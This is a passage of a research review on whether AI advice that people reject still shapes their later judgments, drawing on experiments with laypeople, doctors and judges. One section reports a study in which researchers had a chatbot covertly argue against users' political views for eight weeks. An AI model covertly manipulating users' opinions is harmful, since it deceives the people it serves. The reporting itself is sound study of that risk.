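It is harder to tell whether the advice had this effect on the people who rejected it. People who said "I don't know" with the AI's answer on the screen were also rejecting it. Among paid participants, "I don't know" outnumbered right answers by about three to two without advice, but right answers were twice as common as "I don't know" with advice. A residual influence could produce this change if people who distrusted the AI's answer still felt they ought to give one. Selection could also produce it, because people who had no idea were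 the most likely to take the AI's answer, while people who knew the right answer had good reason to reject it.

The advice also raised confidence. In the one experiment that measured it, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without access to the AI and 76 with it. Most of them were confident in wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much. With such an AI, answering more often could be an improvement.

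### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

All these experiments measured judgments about the question or topic the AI had addressed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) was the first to show that people keep making an AI's errors when they judge later cases without it.

Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, the disease was present if there were more dark cells than light ones. (For the other half, the colors had the opposite meaning.) Participants practiced first and could apply the rule almost perfectly. A supposed AI then labeled each sample. Its labels were correct except for samples that were 40% dark and 60% light, which it always labeled as positive although the rule made them negative.

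In the first experiment, 169 students judged 60 samples, including ten that the AI mislabeled. Students with the AI misjudged 2.2 of those ten on average, while students without it misjudged 0.7.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI. In the third, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table gives the error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always mislabeled.

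| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was present, and the rate was still 13 points higher after it was removed. In the third, errors did not drop significantly when the AI was switched off. People who first practiced without the AI made as many errors as anyone else once they had it.

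Participants also judged samples that were exactly half dark and half light. They had never seen these samples with an AI label, and the rule did not place them in either category. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five samples in the category that the AI's errors favored, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. The figures in the third experiment were 3.7 and 2.7.

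Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People who had let the AI do the work may have been slow to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. The evenly split samples favor the second, because inattention alone would not obviously push answers in the AI's direction. The unaided phase immediately followed the aided one, so the experiments do not show how long the errors would last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced such errors in later experiments.

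This carryover came from advice that people mostly followed or agreed with. In the second experiment, participants gave the same answer as the AI for about 89% of the samples they judged with it. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its label about two-thirds of the time on average, but the standard deviation of the error rate was 39 percentage points, which suggests that some people accepted nearly all of the wrong labels and others almost none. The later errors may have come entirely from the people who had accepted the wrong labels.

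Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably prevent carryover. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. But people can notice an error without rejecting it, and the results compare whole groups, so they do not show how people who rejected every wrong label performed later.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar experiment in which participants rejected the AI's answers more often. They judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They started with a small bias, which disappeared as they practiced alone. Then, for 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the answer of a biased AI and decided whether to change their own. They kept their answer about 67% of the time when the AI disagreed, but their own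 judgments became more biased over time.

Participants answered before seeing the AI's response in each round, so the increasing bias in those first answers carried over from earlier rounds. Rejected advice may have contributed, but so may the advice they accepted in a third of disagreements and the many rounds in which the AI agreed with them.

### Relying on an assistant that is always wrong

Any residual influence of bad advice would matter less over time if rejecting the advice made people more careful with the adviser. Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggest that whether people become more careful depends on whether they find out that the advice was bad.

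Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant that had always been right then persuaded 95% of students on the fifth question, compared with 61% for the one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

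In the earlier conversations of the second experiment, the assistant that was always wrong failed to persuade students in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them. Students felt sure of their answers to those questions but unsure about the fifth question, which probably explains why so many gave in on it. But if their earlier rejections had made them wary of the assistant, it should have been less persuasive on the fifth question than the one that was always right, and it was not.

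A third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the assistant to persuade them. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also compared the conversations to a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons.

| Form of advice | Students learned the correct answers? | Persuaded by assistant that had been right | Persuaded by assistant that had been wrong |
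|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record again made no significant difference. With feedback, students resisted an assistant that had been wrong much better, but two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer on the advice of an assistant that had been right four times. Feedback therefore made people's reliance match the assistant's past accuracy, which protects them only if its future accuracy is similar.

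The confidence ratings in this experiment give rare evidence about people who rejected an AI's advice. On the researchers' scale, moving from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other counts as 100 points. Among students who received feedback and talked to the assistant that had been wrong, 21% switched to its answer, but average confidence moved 24 points in its direction. Even if everyone who switched had moved the full 100 points, they would account for only 21 of those 24 points. The other three must have come from the 79% who kept their answer, an average of nearly four points each. That is equivalent to a fall in confidence from 95% to about 87%.

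The assistant may not have caused the entire fall in confidence. The researchers had chosen each student's most confident correct answer, and an unusually high rating is likely to be lower the second time even if nothing happens in between. The students had also just learned that two of their other confident answers were wrong. Every group received some form of AI advice before rating its confidence again, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to the rejected advice.

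### Evidence that the influence is small or fades

In most of these experiments, people had to deal with the AI's suggestions in a single session on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

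Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

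This is strong evidence that arguments people encounter in passing have little effect on their political views, but weaker evidence about people who consider a suggestion and then reject it. The total effect over eight weeks depends on how many arguments people encountered and how much each one changed their views, and someone who rarely discusses economic policy with a chatbot would have encountered few. In the autocomplete experiments, everyone had to write about the topic and saw suggestions as they wrote. An AI that gives a doctor a recommendation for every scan is more like the autocomplete in this respect, although a doctor's reading of a scan may be harder to change than an opinion on standardized testing.

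Open persuasion had a large effect at first, but other research suggests that most of this kind of effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI immediately shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. When researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the effect was 1.9 points, about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

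These figures include people who changed their minds, so the effect on people who rejected the AI's arguments was probably even smaller. That is only a presumption, because the effects may fade at different rates. People who were persuaded could later hear the other side or return to their old habits of thought, while those who rejected an argument may have been left with a doubt.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed housing, immigration or economic policy with an AI that tried to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident even when the AI supported their views. A person can become less confident without changing sides, so a record of final decisions would not show this effect.

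### The missing experiment

The main experiments separate the three effects of advice from one another better than they separate rejected advice from accepted advice.

| Experiment | Effect it measures | Why it does not isolate rejected advice |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Current judgment | Participants chose whether to accept text |
| Product summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Current judgment | Participants did not have to accept or reject the summary |
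| Film questions (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) | Current judgment, including whether to answer | People who knew the answer were likelier to reject the advice |
| Tissue samples (Vicente and Matute) | Carryover to later judgments | Participants mostly followed or agreed with the AI |
| Wrong assistant (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) | Reliance | The results combine people who had earlier accepted and rejected its advice |
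| Covert arguments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla) | Accumulated effect on an opinion | The average covers people who were persuaded and people who were not |

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see AI advice that almost everyone would reject and then tested them alone on new cases weeks later.

An experiment to test whether withdrawn advice has lasting effects would be fairly simple to run. All participants would first judge a set of cases alone. Half would then see an AI's recommendations and reasons, but learn before making their final decisions that the AI had been faulty and that they should disregard it. The other half would judge the same cases again without advice. The difference between the two groups' final decisions would measure the advice's residual influence on those cases. Several weeks later, both groups would judge new cases alone to measure carryover, then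 a few more with help from a different AI to show whether the episode had changed how much they relied on advice.

The results might still differ when people reject advice on their own initiative. A doctor who overrules an AI because the scan contradicts it has thought about the evidence, while a participant who learns that the AI was faulty may not have. A second version could therefore use recommendations with errors that almost every participant would notice for themselves.

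## Studies of doctors who see an AI reading

Doctors' training might help them resist the influence of AI advice they have rejected. Most studies of doctors have measured how often wrong AI advice misleads them, but a few used measures sensitive enough to detect smaller shifts in their judgment.

### Pathologists estimating tumor cells

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts judged 20 images, first alone and then with an AI. Most had more than 15 years of experience. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure.

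The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The researchers then fitted a formula to the estimates that the experts gave with the AI's help:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

For a given first estimate, an AI figure 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. The weight on the AI was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. An alternative measure that ignores the direction of the shift averaged 0.51 and also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

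The experts still gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But the experts could not be sure which figures were poor, and it can be sensible to give some weight to a source that is often right.

Some of the apparent pull may also have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose a slide is 50% tumor and the AI estimates 52%. If an expert says 35% the first time and 48% two weeks later only because she looked more carefully, she will seem to have moved toward the AI even if she ignored it. Second readings and AI estimates both tend to be close to the truth, so the measured weight on the AI can be positive even if the AI had no influence. A group that read the slides twice without the AI would have shown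 how much of the 0.44 came from rereading alone. The AI probably had some effect, since it isn't obvious that repeating the task would have made the experts more accurate.

An average weight near one-half is also weak evidence about the effect of rejected advice. The experts may have moved halfway toward the AI on every slide, or they may have adopted its figure on half of the slides and ignored it on the others. In the second case, the advice they rejected would have had no effect.

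Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the AI's correct answer. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was correct, so wrong advice misled the experts in more than 7% of the cases where it appeared. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 points.

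Rosbach and colleagues classify the 38 reversals as acceptance of wrong advice, but some may have been rejections as defined here. The hypothetical pathologist who dismissed an AI estimate of 60% and moved from 22% to 27% would count among the 38 if the true share was below 25%, because she crossed the 25% threshold, even though her answer was still 33 points from the AI's. The researchers do not report how many of the 38 ended close to the AI's figure, but they have published the individual responses, so others could check.

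### Radiologists who saw false findings

An earlier experiment with mammograms found larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports how often the radiologists chose the right category.

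| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez notes that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than for systems in clinical use. Collins's objection to the student-performance study could also be raised against this experiment, because the radiologists had been given reason to believe the advice they were using.

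The most experienced radiologists gave the right answer for almost half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so they must have rejected the AI's category in those cases. Some wrong answers were also rejections. If the right category was 2 and the AI suggested 5, a radiologist who chose 3 had rejected the suggestion but may still have moved toward it.

Newer studies often fail to measure partial influence too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents read breast images, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion and as free of it if it matches the truth. Its accuracy scores group the BI-RADS categories into benign, intermediate and malignant. If the AI labels a benign case malignant and a resident chooses intermediate, the answer matches neither the AI nor the truth, yet it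 is what one would expect from someone who rejected the suggestion but was still influenced by it.

A study of brain scans comes closer to measuring such a pull because its readers rated their suspicion on a graded scale. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and was 63% both times for very experienced readers.

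A reader who moves one step up the scale may still have dismissed the AI's finding, so some of this shift could be residual influence from rejected advice. The result for the most experienced readers suggests that expertise may protect against this influence, but each group made only 30 readings of these scans.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers who found one of these cancers while using the AI had overridden it, but those who overlooked one may not have realized there was any advice to reject.

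### Diagnosis with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

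Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports average scores of 84.9% for physicians given error-free AI advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, and some physicians never consulted the AI, so the gap was probably wider for physicians who read a wrong suggestion. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Physicians could reject any suggestion, and the averages combine those who did with those who did not.

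Doctors may also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% with the model, 74% without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Physicians using the model may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this.

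### Useful second looks

Advice can improve a doctor's decision even if the doctor does not simply adopt it, because it can prompt another look at the evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers 12 simulated patients with traumatic injuries. They had limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. They were more likely to decide correctly when an AI display summarized the case and then gave a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Many made an initial decision before the recommendation appeared, then used the recommendation to check it.

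In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed the BI-RADS category about equally often because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or for unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Whether a second look helps depends partly on whether the doctor has new evidence to evaluate, which an overlooked finding provides and trust alone does not. A record of only the residents' final categories would miss the changes in confidence.

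Sánchez reports that in a randomized trial of 105,934 Swedish women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. If false AI findings had often led radiologists to recall healthy women, that figure should have been lower with AI, unless something else in the new procedure offset the effect.

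### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In the experiments with an assistant that was always wrong, students learned to resist it when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Doctors often get less clear feedback, because some patients recover without treatment and others stay ill despite it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from such feedback that an AI had misclassified patients.

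Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both categories recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw the outcome. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

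| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First: less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second: highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second: less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices helped make the false labels look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. In the second experiment, a typical physician would see about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, but about 8 of the others. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients within each category.

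Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it more effective for those patients. They may have learned from the outcomes, or they may have given the drug more often because they already believed it worked. If they did learn, acting against the label gave them evidence that physicians who followed the label did not see.

In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable were not significantly less influenced by its labels. However, they rated it only at the end, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. In practice, doctors would also know more about each patient than a label and an outcome.

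### Detection after the AI is switched off

The best-known study of how doctors perform without AI after they have used it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered four Polish centers that introduced software for marking possible polyps and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

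The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study provides evidence about exposure to AI but not about rejecting its advice, because it did not analyze how the endoscopists responded to the software's marks. They presumably dismissed some and acted on others. If the software caused the decline, the endoscopists may simply have become less vigilant after getting used to its help.

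Other changes could also explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. The centers could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the center that had started with the highest rate, as one would expect if that rate had been high partly by chance. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking for polyps.

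The results with the software switched on are another reason for caution. In the later period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period. Yet Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. The endoscopists may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% may be due to chance.

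Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, trials that compare their aided and unaided work may exaggerate the software's benefits. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI.

### Blame for overriding an AI

A rejected AI finding can change what a doctor does even if it has no effect on what she believes. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives. A radiologist who dismisses a finding may therefore expect a patient's lawyer to use the record against her if she is wrong.

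Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one hypothetical case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

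A simple calculation illustrates how this could affect a decision. Suppose a radiologist considers only her own legal risk and orders a follow-up scan when

chance of a bleed × chance of losing a lawsuit if she misses it × cost of losing > cost of the scan

Suppose also that, with a 56% chance of losing, the scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 4%. If the chance of losing rises to 75%, that threshold falls to about 3%. A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed at 3.5% would then order the scan only because of the AI's finding, even though her estimate had not changed.

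The participants judged a case in which the AI turned out to be right. Doctors who correctly dismiss false alarms are unlikely to end up in court, so jurors rarely see the benefits of overriding an AI. Information about the AI's mistakes can make jurors more lenient toward doctors. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from one-half to one-third.

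Penn State reports that in a later experiment using the same hypothetical case, participants were less likely to blame a radiologist who had reviewed the scan twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 53% still blamed that radiologist. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told the outlet that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

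Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that legal scholars had worried more about doctors being held liable for following unusual AI advice than for rejecting AI advice. But earlier experiments in the United States suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their own cross-national randomized trial examines whether the same pattern holds where court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors.

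There is less evidence that doctors change their decisions because of this risk. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about legal vulnerability when overriding the AI, and 20 said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. The worry may fade with practice. Radiologists interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a program that assessed chest X-rays for the NHS, but soon became comfortable overriding it. They said they knew the patient's history and had seen earlier images, while the program assessed each X-ray in isolation. Sánchez classifies the idea that AI leads doctors to order more tests defensively as an untested hypothesis.

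## Evidence from judges and courts

Judges have more practice than doctors at disregarding what they have seen. A judge often has to look at evidence before ruling it inadmissible, and in a trial without a jury, the same judge must then decide the case without considering it. Experiments that test whether judges can do this measure the lingering influence of rejected information more directly than most studies of AI advice do. Court records cover far more decisions, all made in real cases, but contain less information about what happens after a judge rejects a recommendation.

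### Sentences after a roll of the dice

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments on sentencing that Englich, Mussweiler and Strack published the same year. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave higher sentences.

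Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers produced the sentencing demand themselves by rolling dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same three or nine months. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who had rolled the higher number still gave longer sentences.

Nobody had a good reason to follow the dice, so the results don't depend on who chose to reject the number. But because every participant saw either three months or nine months, the experiments cannot show whether the higher number raised sentences, the lower one reduced them, or both. Both numbers were also believable, since other judges who read the same case gave anything from an acquittal to 15 months. If anchoring comes mainly from people who find a number plausible, as Schweickart argued, these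 numbers were likely to have an effect.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. The difference in sentences was roughly 35% of the difference between the demands, about the same share as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. The judges might have deliberately given a student's opinion a little weight, which they had no reason to do with dice.

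According to Englich, random or irrelevant demands influenced experienced judges as much as junior lawyers, but the experienced judges felt more certain of their sentences. However, a later meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and a number's relevance both affect how strongly the number influences people.

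In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations. If decisions follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a high number would give a larger award or a longer sentence than about 72% of people who saw no number. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the effect was 0.91 standard deviations. The smaller figure is the better guide to residual influence because it comes from comparisons with an unaided group. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs that journals published positive results more readily, so the true effects may be smaller. Most of the studies used laypeople acting as jurors, and many of the numbers were demands from one side in a case, which a juror could reasonably take into account.

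Publication bias probably doesn't explain away anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found a large average effect even after correcting for extensive publication bias. It found a weaker effect, or none, when people merely came across a number, which fits the failed replications of numeric priming.

In real trials, judges hear competing sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defense. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, both demands influenced sentences. Their order made no difference, although Englich had suggested that defendants might do better if the defense made its final case before the prosecution. The results best fit the idea that each demand influenced different people. If so, an average sentence midway between the two demands may combine one group that moved toward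 the prosecution's demand with another that moved toward the defense's.

### Evidence that judges had to ignore

The US Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that in trials without a jury, "judges routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore". *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this presumption on judges at five educational conferences. Each judge ruled on several short written cases. For each case, some judges read a version with inadmissible information and others read the same case without it.

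In one case, a delivery company's truck had hit a 31-year-old teacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, and the judge had to set the damages after leading an unsuccessful settlement conference. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had spoken at the conference only in general terms about wanting money. Others read that the lawyer had demanded $175,000, and a third group read that the demand was $10 million. Evidence rules prohibit using such a demand to establish what a claim is worth.

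Wistrich and colleagues tested seven kinds of inadmissible information, and five of them influenced the judges' rulings:

- demands from a settlement conference
- confidential conversations between a lawyer and client
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- a plaintiff's criminal record
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

Judges were influenced even when the researchers reminded them that the information was inadmissible, or when they had ruled so themselves.

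The judges did disregard the other two kinds of information. What a search had turned up did not affect their decisions about whether the police had good enough grounds for it. They also disregarded a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. A blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), gives conviction rates of 20.7% among judges who knew about the confession and 17.7% among those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, though a single comparison among one county's judges could easily miss a modest effect.

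This design avoids the selection problem that weakens most studies of rejected AI advice. The law required every judge who saw the information to disregard it, and the researchers decided which judges saw it. The difference between judges who saw it and those who didn't therefore estimates its residual influence, at least right after they read the case. The design closely resembles the experiment on withdrawn advice proposed earlier.

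Most of what the judges saw was evidence, though, and some of it was informative. A judge may learn something true about a plaintiff from a criminal record. The law often excludes such information for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as encouraging people to speak openly with their lawyers. A judge who is influenced by it breaks a legal rule but isn't necessarily less accurate. The settlement demand is the closest to a recommendation, because somebody proposes a figure and the judge must arrive at another independently.

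### A recommendation added to a score in Kentucky

US courts commonly use algorithms that predict defendants' behavior, especially in bail decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee telephoned a judge, who had a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The employee could mention a risk level from a simple checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation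 by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could use the high-risk cases for comparison. Across about 131,000 cases, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50% relative to decisions for high-risk defendants. In a narrower comparison of defendants who scored close to the 14-point cut-off, lenient decisions rose by about 40%. These defendants had similar risks, but only those below the cut-off received the recommendation.

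Those figures are too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been considering the risk level in about 80% of cases, and corrected for the rest. After this correction, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. This increase is relative, so if judges had previously been lenient in 20 of every 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 26 to 28.

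If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, this one should have had almost no effect, because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright argues that it instead changed the cost of making a mistake. When a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, people blame the judge. If the judge was following a recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever issued it. In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

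chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose half of defendants who face money bail cannot pay and stay in jail, and the judge gives each detention a weight of 1 and the blame for misconduct a weight of 4. The right-hand side is 0.5. For a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct, the left-hand side is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation to be lenient reduces the weight of blame to 2.5, the left-hand side falls to 0.375 and the judge releases the defendant. The judge's estimate of the risk is 15% in both cases. The same reasoning applied to the radiologist who ordered a scan to avoid a lawsuit, except that the AI's finding made the consequences of a mistake worse.

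Albright's results are consistent with the blame theory but do not rule out two other explanations. Before the law, judges had been lenient in 32% of cases, while the new recommendation to be lenient covered about 90%, so they may have understood it as a message from the legislature about how much risk to accept. Following the recommendation was also slightly easier, because judges had to give a reason only if they overrode it.

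Albright also cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of errors in calculating recommended sentences. When an error made the recommendation too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to shift in the same direction. This suggests that a wrong number can influence sentences in real courts too, although the judges presumably believed the calculation was correct.

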